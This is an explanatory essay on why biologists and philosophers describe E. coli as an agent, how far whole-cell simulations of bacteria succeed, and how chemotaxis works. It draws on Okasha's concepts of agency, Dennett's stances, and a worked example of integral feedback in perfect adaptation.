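# Why E. coli and other simple organisms are described as agents

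## What does it mean to describe a bacterium as an agent?

*Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the lower intestine of warm-blooded animals, is among the best-studied organisms in biology. Biologists describe its behaviour in two ways. A mechanistic model accounts for it in terms of parts and the physical or chemical steps between them. An agent description uses goals, information and choices instead, for example by saying that the cell senses its surroundings, looks for food and decides where to go. Biologists use both kinds of description together, sometimes in the same sentence, and philosophers and biologists disagree about what purpose the agent description serves.

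An *E. coli* cell is about two micrometres long and one wide and holds some three million protein molecules, according to ECMDB's *Escherichia coli Statistics*. It weighs about a trillionth of a gram and copies itself in about fifty minutes, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *biology by numbers*. K-12, the standard laboratory strain, has 4,623 genes. *Data Incompleteness May form a Hard-to-Overcome Barrier to Decoding Life's Mechanism* reports a search of the gene databases that found no experimentally established function for 1,600 of them.

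The parts that guide swimming are much better understood. *Bayesian-based decipherment of in-depth information in bacterial chemical sensing beyond pleasant/unpleasant responses* lists five receptor proteins: Tsr responds to the amino acid serine, Tar to aspartate and maltose, Trg to the sugars ribose and galactose, Tap to dipeptides (linked pairs of amino acids), and Aer to the cell's redox state, roughly its supply of electrons for energy. Tsr and Tar also detect repellents. The cell swims with up to eight flagella, long helical filaments with a rotary motor at the base of each. *A Multi-Scale Approach to Modeling E. coli Chemotaxis* describes how a flow of protons drives these motors at about 100 turns a second. When all the motors turn counterclockwise, the filaments form a bundle and push the cell forward in a "run". When any motor turns clockwise, the bundle loosens and the cell "tumbles"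 to a random new heading. The cell cannot steer, so it can only vary how long it runs before the next tumble.

### One event, told twice

*Multiple functions of flagellar motility and chemotaxis in bacterial physiology* (Colin, Ni and colleagues, 2021) describes the chemistry that lets a cell respond when ribose is more concentrated in one direction. The cell's receptors sit in clusters with an enzyme, CheA, which attaches phosphate groups to a small protein, CheY. Phosphorylated CheY drifts to the motors, binds to them and makes them turn clockwise, which causes a tumble. When the cell happens to swim towards more ribose, the receptors change shape and CheA slows down. Another enzyme, CheZ, keeps removing phosphate from CheY, so the level of phosphorylated CheY soon falls, the motors keep turning counterclockwise, and the run lasts longer.

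Meanwhile two slower enzymes, CheR and CheB, offset the effect of the sugar by adding and removing methyl groups on the receptors. Because their adjustments lag behind changes in concentration, the receptors respond to whether the concentration is rising, not just how high it is. The cell still tumbles at random, but its runs up the gradient last longer than its runs down, so over many runs it drifts towards the ribose. Biologists call this chemotaxis, movement up or down a chemical gradient.

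In *Motile Behavior of Bacteria* (2000), Howard Berg wrote that the cell moves towards regions "it deems more favorable" by measuring chemicals and "deciding whether life is getting better or worse". *More Tricks in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, a news item from his department, Harvard MCB, says that the cell compares the past second with the few seconds before it and keeps going if there is more of the chemicals it "likes". Berg spent his career studying the motors and receptors, so he did not choose his words out of ignorance of the mechanism.

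Colin and colleagues write that biologists can model a typical cell in a simple gradient "down to minute quantitative details". Saying that the cell seeks and decides is briefer than such a model, and it also brings in a goal, which the list of reactions does not contain. If ribose sped CheA up instead of slowing it down, the cell would swim steadily away from its food. Its chemistry would be just as lawful, and a model of it just as complete. Most people would call such a cell defective, but they could do so only by assuming a goal. Even a model of the whole cell, exact to the last molecule, would not supply one. Colin and colleagues also distinguish mechanism from function, since they think biologists understand how chemotaxis works far better than what it does for the cell.

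### Four concepts of agent

Some of the disagreement is about what the word "agent" means. Samir Okasha, a philosopher of biology, distinguishes four concepts of agent used in various fields, and *E. coli* fits some of them better than others.

A *minimal* agent is anything that does things, as opposed to having things happen to it. Okasha uses an example from the philosopher Fred Dretske, in which a rat's paw moves towards a lever. The movement is behaviour if its immediate cause is inside the rat, which rules out cases where an experimenter moves the paw. A bacterium therefore counts as a minimal agent because it swims, although drifting in a current would not be enough. Beating hearts also count, so the definition is broad. Tyler Burge, another philosopher, uses a stricter one that is meant to exclude bacteria.

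An *intelligent* agent, in the sense that Okasha takes from artificial intelligence, senses its environment and changes its behaviour in response, so even a thermostat counts. Okasha thinks that virtually all organisms qualify, including microbes. The simplest kind is the "reflex agent", whose behaviour depends only on what it senses at that moment. *E. coli* is slightly more sophisticated, because the methyl groups on its receptors act as a memory of a few seconds.

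The idea of a *rational* agent comes from economics and means an agent whose choices maximise its utility. This involves less psychology than it sounds, because any agent whose choices are consistent (for example, it never prefers A to B, B to C and C to A) behaves as if it had a utility for each option and always chose the option with the highest. Researchers have tested rats, pigeons and insects for this kind of consistency. Okasha holds that many animals with nervous systems make real choices, and notes that proponents of "basal cognition", who look for cognition in organisms without neurons, would extend the claim. Whether *E. coli* qualifies is therefore open. The definition does not exclude it, because an experimenter could in principle offer cells pairs of chemicals and check whether their preferences are consistent.

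Finally, an *intentional* agent acts because of its beliefs, desires and intentions. Okasha denies that bacteria are agents in this sense. A bacterium that swims up an oxygen gradient does not do so because it believes there is oxygen ahead and wants to reach it, and the correct explanation is not psychological. He assumes that all parties agree, and they probably do about belief in the full sense. But in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, Bourrat and Barron (2026) call it debatable whether a bacterium in a gradient has some sort of representation of its environment, which is at least a related question.

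### Useful fiction or literal truth

Okasha also asks why anyone would want the word "agent" in biology, and he finds two motives that lead to quite different claims.

The organism-as-agent heuristic is the claim that treating organisms as if they were agents is *useful* for explaining how evolution shaped them. A biologist may explain why a female rat kills a malformed pup by saying that the rat knows the pup will not survive and does not want to waste resources on it, but the biologist need not suppose that the rat reasons this way. Wilson, reviewing Okasha's book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, cites a simpler example, a cactus whose goal is to survive and whose strategy against grazing animals is to grow spines. The theoretical biologist Alan Grafen has developed a mathematical version in which the organism "chooses" its traits from a feasible set to maximise an objective function, the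 quantity that a system is modelled as maximising or minimising. Here, the function measures Darwinian fitness.

According to the organisms-are-agents thesis, organisms *really have* attributes of agency. Its defenders want to explain what distinguishes an organism from an organ, a tissue or a species, and some also want to correct gene-centred biology. The thesis is about what organisms do now, so it would hold equally for a bacterium assembled in a laboratory yesterday. The heuristic of treating organisms as agents to explain their evolution would not apply to that bacterium, because it would have no evolutionary past.

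The thesis and the heuristic need different concepts of agent. Okasha matches the thesis with the intelligent agent. *E. coli* meets that standard, but so do organelles and the immune system, so the concept cannot capture what is special about organisms. He thinks the missing ingredient is autonomy. The heuristic goes with the rational or the intentional agent, and *E. coli* meets those standards doubtfully or not at all. This does not undermine the heuristic, because an "as if" description is only needed when the literal one is false. To object to describing bacteria as if they had beliefs, a critic would have to show that the description misleads, not just that bacteria have no beliefs.

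Okasha argues that describing an organism as an agent misleads unless the organism has what he calls unity of purpose, meaning that its traits evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal, its fitness. Some flowering plants do not fully meet this condition, because genes in their mitochondria make the plant male-sterile, which helps those genes spread but does not serve the plant. Wilson objects that unity comes in degrees, in people as much as in plants, so biologists cannot use the condition to decide exactly when to stop describing organisms as agents. The objection seems right, but such internal conflict is still a good reason for caution.

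### Dennett's three stances

The best-known version of the as-if approach predates these distinctions. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) described three strategies for predicting what a system will do.

- In the physical stance, one works out what the system consists of and applies the laws of physics. A cook who knows what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner is using it.
- In the design stance, one ignores the physical details and assumes that the thing will work as designed. Anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The prediction fails if somebody pumps the clock full of liquid helium, and then one has to go back to physics.
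- In the intentional stance, one treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, and predicts that it will act to get what it wants. A chess computer will not take your knight because it knows that this would cost it a rook, and it does not want that.

Berg's opening paragraph on *E. coli* uses all three kinds of description. It describes a motor 45 nanometres across, a set of "particle counters, rate meters, and gear boxes", and a cell that decides whether life is improving.

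Dennett's own view of what follows is harder to pin down. In *True Believers* he holds that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and voluminously is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word". In an earlier passage, which beim Graben (2018), in *Contextual emergence of intentionality*, quotes, he claims only that one can explain and predict such systems by ascribing beliefs to them, and he sets aside whether they really have any. (He also argued that a predictor with nothing but physics would miss real patterns in behaviour.)

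Either way, the stance is easy to adopt. Dennett mentions an electrician who told him that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked. Beim Graben describes an experiment in which two physicists floated tiny nickel spheres on water in an alternating magnetic field, and the spheres assembled into snake-like chains. With a plastic bead for a head, a chain swam about, picked up loose spheres and grew faster as it did so. People who watched the videos saw a hungry predator, although mechanics, electromagnetism and fluid dynamics explain everything the chain did. The ease with which observers describe *E. coli* as wanting and deciding is therefore weak evidence about the bacterium itself. It matters much more how many correct, non-obvious predictions these descriptions yield.

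### Why biologists came to distrust purpose

Many biologists are warier of such language than Dennett, and Dresow and Love (2023) trace the reasons in *Teleonomy*. Teleology, explanation by goals or purposes, was associated with views that biologists wanted to reject. Natural theologians such as William Paley had argued from the apparent design of organisms to a divine designer. Vitalists such as the embryologist Hans Driesch held that physics and chemistry could not account for development, so they also invoked a purposive agency. Darwin's natural selection explained apparent design without a designer, but in the decades after his death, theories in which evolution itself strives towards something, such as Henri Bergson's, won a large following. Some of the suspicion of teleology extended to the study of adaptation, which for a time was barely respectable.

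In 1958 the biologist Colin Pittendrigh proposed a new word. Biologists should call end-directed systems "teleonomic", he wrote, to make clear that recognising a goal does not mean treating the goal as a cause. Fish have swim bladders that keep them buoyant, but the need for buoyancy did not reach back and produce the bladder. (Pittendrigh blamed this mistake on Aristotle, who according to Dresow and Love never made it.)

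The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr narrowed the meaning of "teleonomic" to describe only processes guided by a program, as a genetic program shaped by selection guides a migrating bird. *Foundational issues of network models in biology* quotes his later requirement that the program be "something material" and that it exist before the process begins, so the cause comes before its effect. Evolution is not teleonomic under this definition, because no program directs it.

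The word "teleonomy" then picked up too many meanings. George Williams used it for a field of study, and Jacques Monod used it for the basic "project" of every living thing. From the 1970s, philosophers also showed that one accepted kind of explanation was already teleological: a trait exists because of what it does, in the sense that earlier copies of it did the same thing and selection kept them. Dresow and Love conclude that biology no longer needs the term. Bourrat and Barron still find it useful. For them, a teleonomic explanation is a compact description in terms of purpose that assumes an underlying mechanism. A full mechanistic account of the heart would fill a book, but "the heart is for pumping blood" is often all that anyone needs. They also count talk of bacteria "seeking" nutrients as teleonomic, and treat it as metaphor. Such shorthand can suggest hypotheses, but it can also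 mislead badly. Biologists once believed that the role of worker bees was to serve the queen, which kept them from seeing how much the workers collectively control her.

### Goals, functions and natural selection

Talk of purpose in biology conflates the goal of an organism, the function of a part and the tendency of natural selection. If a bacterium has a goal, it belongs to the whole cell. Bourrat and Barron propose a rough test for identifying systems that might have goals, which is whether the system can maintain itself and reproduce when placed at random in its normal environment. A free-living bacterium passes, but a heart does not, and by the same reasoning neither would a detached flagellum. Passing the test does not prove that a system has goals, and which goal one names depends on the time span. A cheetah's goal is to catch prey in the short term or to leave offspring in the long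 term, while for *E. coli* it might be to reach sugar in the next minute or to divide within the hour.

Parts such as the heart or the flagellar motor have functions. The motor is for swimming in the sense that cells have motors today because motors moved the cells' ancestors to better places.

Natural selection has neither a goal nor a function. *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality* stresses that selection does not anticipate which designs will fit their surroundings. Okasha therefore defends describing the products of selection as agents, but thinks that describing selection itself as an agent often leads to confusion. Wilson reports that Okasha finds no theoretical justification even for the general claim that selection maximises fitness.

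In a well-stirred flask, the three no longer coincide. The sugar is equally concentrated everywhere, so a cell gains nothing by swimming, yet Colin and colleagues estimate that building and driving the flagella takes up to several percent of its protein and energy. The cells would still swim up a gradient if they met one, and their motors are still for swimming, given how they came to exist. But selection in that flask favours cells that build fewer flagella, so the population could lose them over many generations without any cell trying to get rid of them.

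## How far can E. coli be simulated, and why is a simulation hard to understand?

Computers can simulate a bacterium from birth to division, but simulations of *E. coli* still leave out the functions of most of its genes. A whole-cell model is a computer simulation meant to cover all of a cell's main processes together, such as copying DNA, making proteins and processing nutrients. The first one simulated *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a parasite with one of the smallest known genomes. *Multi-scale models of whole cells* (Georgouli, Yeom and colleagues, 2023) describes how the programmers divided the cell's activity into 28 modules and used whatever mathematics suited each one. The modules run separately for a short time, such as one simulated second. The program then uses their results to update 16 variables that describe the state of the cell, and the modules run again from the new values. The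 program filled nearly 3,000 pages and took about a day to simulate one cell cycle.

### The whole-cell model of *E. coli*

*E. coli* has nearly ten times as many genes as *M. genitalium* and about fifty times as many molecules. The laboratory of Stanford bioengineer Markus Covert, which built the *M. genitalium* model, leads the main attempt to simulate *E. coli*. *Simultaneous cross-evaluation of heterogeneous E. coli datasets via mechanistic simulation* (Macklin, Ahn-Horst and colleagues, 2020) presents a model with more than 10,000 equations and 19,119 parameters. The model accounts for the functions of 1,214 genes, or 43% of the well-annotated genes and about a quarter of all *E. coli* genes. Every parameter value comes from measurements on *E. coli*, whereas only 27.5% of the values in the earlier model came from *M. genitalium*. The team could therefore use the new model to check whether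 decades of published measurements agree with each other.

The published measurements mostly agree with each other, but the exceptions were serious. When the team ran the model with the published values unchanged, the simulated cells took a median of 125 minutes to double, compared with 44 minutes for real cells in the same glucose medium. The data implied too little output from the ribosomes, which build proteins, and from the RNA polymerases, which copy genes into RNA. Raising the production of both fixed the problem, but raising either alone did not. The team calculated the new values from the measured doubling time, so the model was fitted to the correct growth rate and did not predict it. The corrected numbers of ribosomes and polymerases also matched estimates that the team had kept out of the model, which is stronger evidence for it.

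Some of the enzyme measurements also conflicted with the rest of the data. The metabolism module finds reaction rates by minimising a function that penalises departures from the rates implied by the enzyme measurements. When the model used all of these measurements, the simulated cells did not grow properly. The team narrowed the problem to eight reactions, simulated all 256 combinations of including or excluding their measurements, and dropped the measurements for four. One of these was for the enzyme NADH dehydrogenase. A newer measurement of its speed, which the team had not used to build the model, was about 23 times higher than the older ones and closer to what the simulations implied.

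In the simulations, more than half of *E. coli*'s genes produce an RNA copy less than once per cell cycle. For each of 23 proteins considered essential, the simulated cell sometimes has no working copy. One enzyme that helps make folates, for example, averages about 44 copies per cell but sometimes drops to zero. The cell's stock of a folate compound then shrinks, but the cell survives because the stock lasts until the enzyme returns and quickly refills it.

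The model's clearest predictions were about how long proteins last. Biologists often estimate this with the "N-end rule", which infers a protein's half-life from its amino acid sequence. In a steadily growing culture, cells must on average make each protein as fast as they lose it through breakdown and dilution. For 85% of proteins, the calculated rates of production and loss agreed to within a factor of ten. The team picked seven of the proteins whose rates differed by more than that, predicted whether each one's true half-life was longer or shorter than the rule implied, and then measured it. All seven predictions were correct. The sample is small, but nobody could have fitted the model to these measurements, because the team made them after the predictions.

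The original model had, in effect, a separate version for each of three growth media, with fixed rates for making RNA and protein. *An expanded whole-cell model of E. coli links cellular physiology with mechanisms* (Ahn-Horst, Mille and colleagues, 2022) replaced these fixed rates with simulated chemistry. The expanded model adds ppGpp, a small molecule that accumulates when nutrients run short and reduces ribosome production. It also adds rates for making and using amino acids, and the regulation of 1,052 more genes. The growth rate now follows from the state of the simulated cell. The table gives average doubling times, in minutes, for cells growing on glucose with various supplements.

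| Supplement | Earlier version | Ahn-Horst and colleagues | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| All amino acids | 25.8 | 27.5 | 22.5 |
| 12 amino acids | not simulated | 31.3 | 26.6 |
| 6 amino acids | not simulated | 40.9 | 30.1 |
| None | 47.7 | 52.4 | 37.7 |

The averages are a little worse than before, though measured doubling times also vary (Macklin and colleagues used 44 minutes for cells without a supplement). But the differences between individual cells are much more realistic. Without a supplement, the standard deviation of the doubling time is 14% of the average, compared with 2% in the earlier version and 15% in real cultures. The extended model also puts the two intermediate media in the right order, although the team did not fit it to either.

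Work on the model continues. Georgouli and colleagues describe an extension which showed that the rates measured in the laboratory for one step in protein production are too slow to maintain a cell's proteins. *The EcoCyc database (2025)*, by Karp, Paley and colleagues, reports that EcoCyc, a reference database on *E. coli*, now offers output from a whole-cell model that uses EcoCyc's latest data. Vivarium Collective's *v2ecoli Simulation Report* (2026) documents an April 2026 run in which a version on new software simulates one cell until it divides, then simulates its daughters.

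Better software cannot supply gene functions that nobody has discovered. *The y-ome defines the 35% of Escherichia coli genes...* (2019), by Ghatak, King and colleagues, counts 1,600 genes without an established function and reports no evidence of any kind for 111 of them. *Revisiting the y-ome of Escherichia coli* (2024), by Moore, Caspi and colleagues, still puts the share of poorly characterised genes at about 35%. Cells tend to express these genes at low levels, so some of them may matter little in a laboratory flask, but Ghatak and colleagues note that experiments often implicate them in visible traits. Biologists can compute many aspects of *E. coli* growing in a few well-studied media, but not the whole organism.

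### A smaller cell in space and time

Simulations of a simpler bacterium, JCVI-syn3A, are closer to complete. Researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute gave it a synthetic genome, cut down to little more than a cell needs to grow and divide. It has 493 genes on 543,000 base pairs of DNA, according to *Dynamics of chromosome organization in a minimal bacterial cell*. In *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026) simulated its full life cycle in three dimensions, tracking where molecules are as well as how many there are.

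*Chromosome segregation in a minimal bacterial cell driven by SMC protein complexes* reports that, on average over 50 simulated cells, DNA copying starts about 5 minutes into the cycle and finishes at 50, the volume has doubled by 65, and the cell divides at 105. The J. Craig Venter Institute's *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* (2026) puts the average simulated cycle within two minutes of the real one. Thornburg and colleagues also reproduced the measured lifetimes of RNA molecules, the number of ribosomes, and the ratio of DNA near the start of the copying route to DNA near its end. Some of this agreement is less impressive because the team used experiments to guide the model as well as to test it, for example by constraining the cell's growth with microscope images.

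Each simulated cycle took four to six days on two high-performance graphics processors (GPUs), and the 50 cells together used 15,000 GPU hours, according to the Center for Quantitative Cell Biology's *QCB team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* (2026). At six days per cycle, the simulation runs about eighty times slower than the cell. It does not follow individual atoms, and would be even slower if it did.

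### Missing data, computing cost and the human reader

Missing data, the amount of computation required, and the limits of what a human reader can follow can each make it hard to use such a simulation to understand a bacterium. Progress on one of these problems may not help with the others.

Missing data is a problem even for the minimal cell. ScienceBlog reports that the simulation of JCVI-syn3A pushes the two daughter chromosomes apart with an artificial force, because nobody knows how the real cell separates them. *Investigation of Genome Biology by Synthetic Genome Engineering* reports that an earlier model of the same organism turned up 30 essential genes of unknown function, and researchers later used prediction methods to assign functions to them. The *M. genitalium* model reproduced many measurements even though some of its enzyme values were off by up to four orders of magnitude.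 Researchers found these errors by comparing the model's predictions for single-gene deletions with real growth rates. Experiments can fix problems like these, but slowly.

Whole-cell simulations also take a lot of computing time, and machine learning already helps with this. *Accelerated design of Escherichia coli reduced genomes using a whole-cell model* (2025) describes a "surrogate", a program trained on the output of the *E. coli* whole-cell model to predict whether a cell will divide. It cut computing time by 95%. The researchers then used it to design a simulated *E. coli* without 40% of the modelled genes, and the full model confirmed that the reduced cell still divides. A real cell without those genes might not, since a gene can look dispensable in a model that leaves out part of what it does. The surrogate doesn't make the simulation easier to understand. If anything, it is harder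 to learn from than the full model, because it predicts division without simulating the chemistry that leads to it.

Even a complete and correct model of *E. coli* that ran instantly would be hard for a person to understand. If a user asked why a particular cell divided late, the program could list every reaction in that cell since birth. The list would contain the answer, but it would be too long for anyone to read. Macklin and colleagues faced a mild version of this problem. They had written every equation in their model, but they could not tell by inspection which parameters made their cells grow too slowly. They had to experiment on the model much as a biologist would experiment on a cell. They ran 20,000 short simulations, each with a random tenth of the parameters raised or lowered fivefold, and looked for statistical patterns. Ahn-Horst and colleagues also found behavior they had not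 expected in their model. In some simulated cells with altered regulation, amino acid levels rose and fell in regular cycles.

Large simulations can still help us understand cells. The explanation of how a cell survives without an essential enzyme came from a model with thousands of equations, yet it takes only a few sentences. But researchers had to find the relevant enzyme and trace its product themselves.

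### The microprocessor and the radio

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested a version of the idea that the usual methods of experimental biology can explain a system, given enough data. They simulated, transistor by transistor, the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that powered early home computers and game consoles. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours". Unlike neuroscientists, they had a complete wiring diagram, a perfect recording of every part and the freedom to repeat any experiment. They also knew what a correct explanation looks like, because engineers designed the chip. Transistors form logic gates, gates form units such as adders and registers, and these units carry out a program's instructions.

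Jonas and Kording then analysed the chip as though it were a brain. They disabled transistors one at a time and found some whose loss stopped only one of the games from starting. These transistors do simple jobs that aren't specific to any game, so a neuroscientist who called them "Donkey Kong transistors" would be wrong. Jonas and Kording also looked for transistors whose activity tracked the brightness of the picture, averaged the activity over regions of the chip, and used statistics to infer which regions influenced which. They found plenty of structure, some of it similar to published results about brains, and one method picked up signals related to the chip's clock. But none of the methods recovered the hierarchy that engineers would use to explain the chip.

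Jonas and Kording's test shows that complete data and a perfect simulation do not guarantee a correct explanation. Brains differ from chips in many ways, as they acknowledge, and a better method might have succeeded where the ones they tried failed. The test cannot show that a cell has a neat hierarchy, since nobody designed cells to be readable. The lesson about disabling parts also applies to genetics, where researchers routinely delete a gene, see which trait disappears and name the gene after it.

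Yuri Lazebnik, who studied how cells kill themselves, had made a similar complaint fifteen years earlier in *Can a Biologist Fix a Radio?* (2002). He imagined biologists trying to fix a broken radio without knowing how radios work. They buy many identical working radios, open them, and classify the parts by shape and colour. Then they remove parts one by one to see which ones the radio needs to play music. This might let them repair a radio with a burnt-out part, but it would not help with a radio whose parts are out of tune though they all look normal, because their catalogue doesn't show how the parts should be set. Engineers can fix such a radio because they have a precise, quantitative language for circuits, and Lazebnik thought biology needed one too.

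The *E. coli* whole-cell model is partly an answer to Lazebnik. It uses an exact, quantitative language, and the fault that slowed the simulated cells was the kind he had in mind, since all the parts were there but some of their settings were wrong. But an engineer can also recognize units such as an amplifier or a tuner in a circuit diagram, and so can read it without tracing every wire. The model's ten thousand equations don't come grouped into such units, so a reader still has to work out which details can be ignored.

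### Why a short description can work

Many details can usually be ignored. In *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* (2007), Ryan Gutenkunst and colleagues examined 17 published models of processes such as metabolism, signalling and daily rhythms. They calculated how much each model's behaviour changes when its parameters change slightly, alone or in combination. In every model, a few "stiff" combinations of parameters had a large effect, while many "sloppy" combinations could vary enormously with hardly any effect. The sensitivities, measured by squared changes in behaviour, spanned a factor of more than a million.

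Two parameters are enough to see how this happens. Suppose that a cell starts making a protein at a constant rate of *a* copies per minute, and that a fraction *b* of the existing copies is lost each minute. The number of copies *n* then changes at the rate *a* − *bn*. If the cell starts with none, the number after *t* minutes is

*n*(*t*) = (*a*/*b*)(1 − e^(−*bt*)).

The last part of the formula soon gets close to 1, after which the number of copies is almost exactly *a*/*b*.

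| Copies made per minute (*a*) | Fraction lost per minute (*b*) | *a*/*b* | Copies after an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 998 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 200 | 0.1 | 2,000 | 1,995 |
| 200 | 0.05 | 4,000 | 3,801 |

Doubling both rates changes the result by about a quarter of one percent, while doubling *a* and halving *b* nearly quadruples it, so the first combination is sloppy and the second is stiff. A calculation like that of Gutenkunst and colleagues quantifies the difference. Suppose an experimenter counts the copies in the first cell after 30 and 60 minutes. For small proportional changes in *a* and *b*, the sum of the squared proportional changes in the two counts is a quadratic function of those changes, and its matrix has eigenvalues of about 3.7 and 0.0055. Each eigenvalue measures the sensitivity to one combination of the parameters. The larger, which is about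 670 times the smaller, corresponds roughly to moving *a* and *b* in opposite directions, and the smaller corresponds roughly to moving them together.

The ratio of *a* and *b* is therefore enough to predict the number of copies after an hour, without knowing their individual values. This is a simple example of coarse-graining, which means replacing many detailed variables with a few summary variables that still predict what is of interest. Which summary works depends on the question. The ratio alone can't predict the number of copies five minutes after production starts, when the cell in the first row has 393 and the cell in the second row has 632, although the ratio is the same for both.

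Sloppiness also helps explain why it is so hard to build a model from separate measurements. Gutenkunst and colleagues found that fitting all the parameters together to a system's overall behaviour can give good predictions even when most individual values remain very uncertain. Measuring the parameters one at a time works only if the measurements are precise and nearly complete, because a single bad value can shift a stiff combination. This may partly explain why the simulated cells doubled in 125 minutes when Macklin and colleagues combined thousands of published values. In their 20,000 test simulations, the growth rate also depended mainly on a small group of parameters, which is some evidence of sloppiness. But the models that Gutenkunst and colleagues studied were far smaller, so it is a guess that a whole-cell model behaves the same way.

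If behaviour depends on a few combinations of parameters, it can have a short and accurate description, but that description need not involve goals. In the example, the short description is "about *a*/*b* copies", which is a ratio of two rates. If an experimenter destroyed half of the copies, the number would climb back to 1,000, which is some evidence for saying that the cell "wants" 1,000 copies. But the same equation describes a bucket that sits under a running tap and leaks in proportion to how much water it holds. If someone scoops out half of the water, the level recovers in the same way, and we can explain that recovery without supposing that the bucket wants to be full.

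## What does the goal of finding food explain about how E. coli swims?

Biologists can explain how *E. coli* swims in purely chemical terms, by following the signal along a pathway from the receptors to the motors, so the goal of finding food is worth mentioning only if it helps to predict something. The goal helps to explain a fact about the cell if a person who has never seen this pathway could work the fact out from the physics of small objects in water and the cell's need to climb chemical gradients. But the goal adds little if someone with a rough sketch of the pathway, and no idea what it is for, could work out the same fact just as easily.

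### From the receptor to the motor

An adaptor protein called CheW connects CheA to the receptors. Attractant slows CheA, so less phosphorylated CheY reaches the motors and the cell tumbles less often. According to *The Baffling Intelligence of a Single Cell*, CheY takes about a tenth of a second to drift from the receptors to a motor, and a run usually lasts about a second, ten times as long as a tumble.

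The enzymes CheR, which adds methyl groups to the receptors, and CheB, which removes them, then undo the effect. *Evolutionary Genomics Suggests That CheV Is an Additional Adaptor* explains that methylation makes CheA more active, so extra methyl groups can offset the effect of extra attractant. *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited* (Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues, 2021) puts CheA's response time at about 0.05 seconds and the adaptation time at about 10 seconds. Because adaptation lags behind the response, the cell has a memory of the last several seconds.

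This sketch is enough to predict what happens when an experimenter deletes a gene. *Design and Diversity in Bacterial Chemotaxis* (Rao, Kirby and Arkin, 2004) lists the results. Cells without CheY only run, because nothing makes their motors turn clockwise. Cells without CheR also only run, because their receptors have too few methyl groups to keep CheA active. Cells without CheB only tumble. The goal of finding food doesn't predict which deletions cause running and which cause tumbling, since cells that can do only one or the other are bad at finding food.

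### Why the cell compares over time

In principle, the cell could compare concentrations at its two ends instead of relying on memory. Rao and colleagues write that most bacteria are too small to do this, and a rough calculation shows why.

In the gentlest gradient that Mattingly and colleagues used in 2021, the concentration changes by about 10% per millimetre. Between the two ends of a cell, which is two micrometres long, it differs by 0.02%. Their cells swam at about 23 micrometres per second, so during a one-second run straight up the gradient the concentration changes by about 0.23%, more than ten times as much.

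The size of the difference matters because molecules reach the cell at random. If a sensor catches *N* molecules on average, the actual count typically varies by about √*N*. *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules* (Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues, 2024) estimates that about 120,000 molecules per second reach the cell's sensor at a concentration of one micromolar. A one-second count is therefore uncertain by about 350, or 0.3%, which is close to the change over a run. To reduce the uncertainty to 0.02%, the cell would need to count 25 million molecules, which would take more than three minutes. The cell would lose its heading long before then, because tumbles and collisions with water molecules turn it around within a second or two.

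The goal of finding food helps explain why *E. coli* compares concentrations over time. The argument uses only this task, the cell's size and speed, and the physics of diffusion, so it applies to any bacterium of similar size and speed, whatever its proteins. A list of *E. coli*'s reactions would show that the cell compares over time, but not that the alternative would fail.

### Perfect adaptation

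If an experimenter adds attractant evenly to the water and leaves it there, the cells tumble less for a while and then return to their earlier rate of tumbling. Biologists call an exact return perfect adaptation. *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation* states that strictly perfect adaptation may be extremely rare, and that near-perfect adaptation may be good enough for a living cell. Even a close return is surprising, because the added attractant is a lasting disturbance. If someone turned up the tap over the leaking bucket and left it that way, the water would stay at a higher level.

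In 1997 Naama Barkai and Stanislas Leibler proposed an explanation, which Rao and colleagues describe. CheB removes methyl groups only from active receptors. Later and more detailed models added that CheR attaches them only to inactive ones. Let *a* be the fraction of receptors that are active, which also sets the activity of CheA, and let *m* be the average number of methyl groups on a receptor. In the simplest version, CheR adds methyl groups at the rate *R*(1 − *a*) and CheB removes them at the rate *Ba*, so

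d*m*/d*t* = *R*(1 − *a*) − *Ba* = *k*(*a*₀ − *a*), where *k* = *R* + *B* and *a*₀ = *R*/(*R* + *B*).

Methylation stops changing only when *a* equals *a*₀. The concentration of attractant does not appear in the equation, so a change in concentration changes *a* at once but does not affect where *a* settles. This holds only if methylation raises activity, so that the correction goes in the right direction, and if the receptors have room for more methyl groups.

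Engineers call this arrangement integral feedback. *m* is a running total, or integral, of past differences between *a*₀ and *a*, so it keeps changing as long as the two differ. *A biomolecular proportional integral controller based on feedback regulations* credits a 2000 analysis by Yi and colleagues with showing that perfect adaptation in chemotaxis results from integral feedback.

Suppose, for example, *a* = 2^*m*/(2^*m* + *c*), where *c* is the concentration in arbitrary units. Each extra methyl group then makes up for one doubling of the concentration. If *R* is 0.2 per second and *B* is 0.4 per second, *a*₀ is one third. The table shows what happens when the concentration jumps and stays at its new value.

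| Concentration | Activity before | Just after | 10 seconds later | 1 minute later | Methyl groups, start and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 8 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 1 and 2 |
| 64 to 128 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 5 and 6 |
| 4 to 64 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 1 and 5 |

A doubling has the same effect at a low background as at a high one, so the cell stays sensitive to relative changes wherever it is. (Real cells sense gradients across five orders of magnitude of concentration. Rao and colleagues write that their models do not reproduce this range, and that receptors probably achieve it by working together in clusters.)

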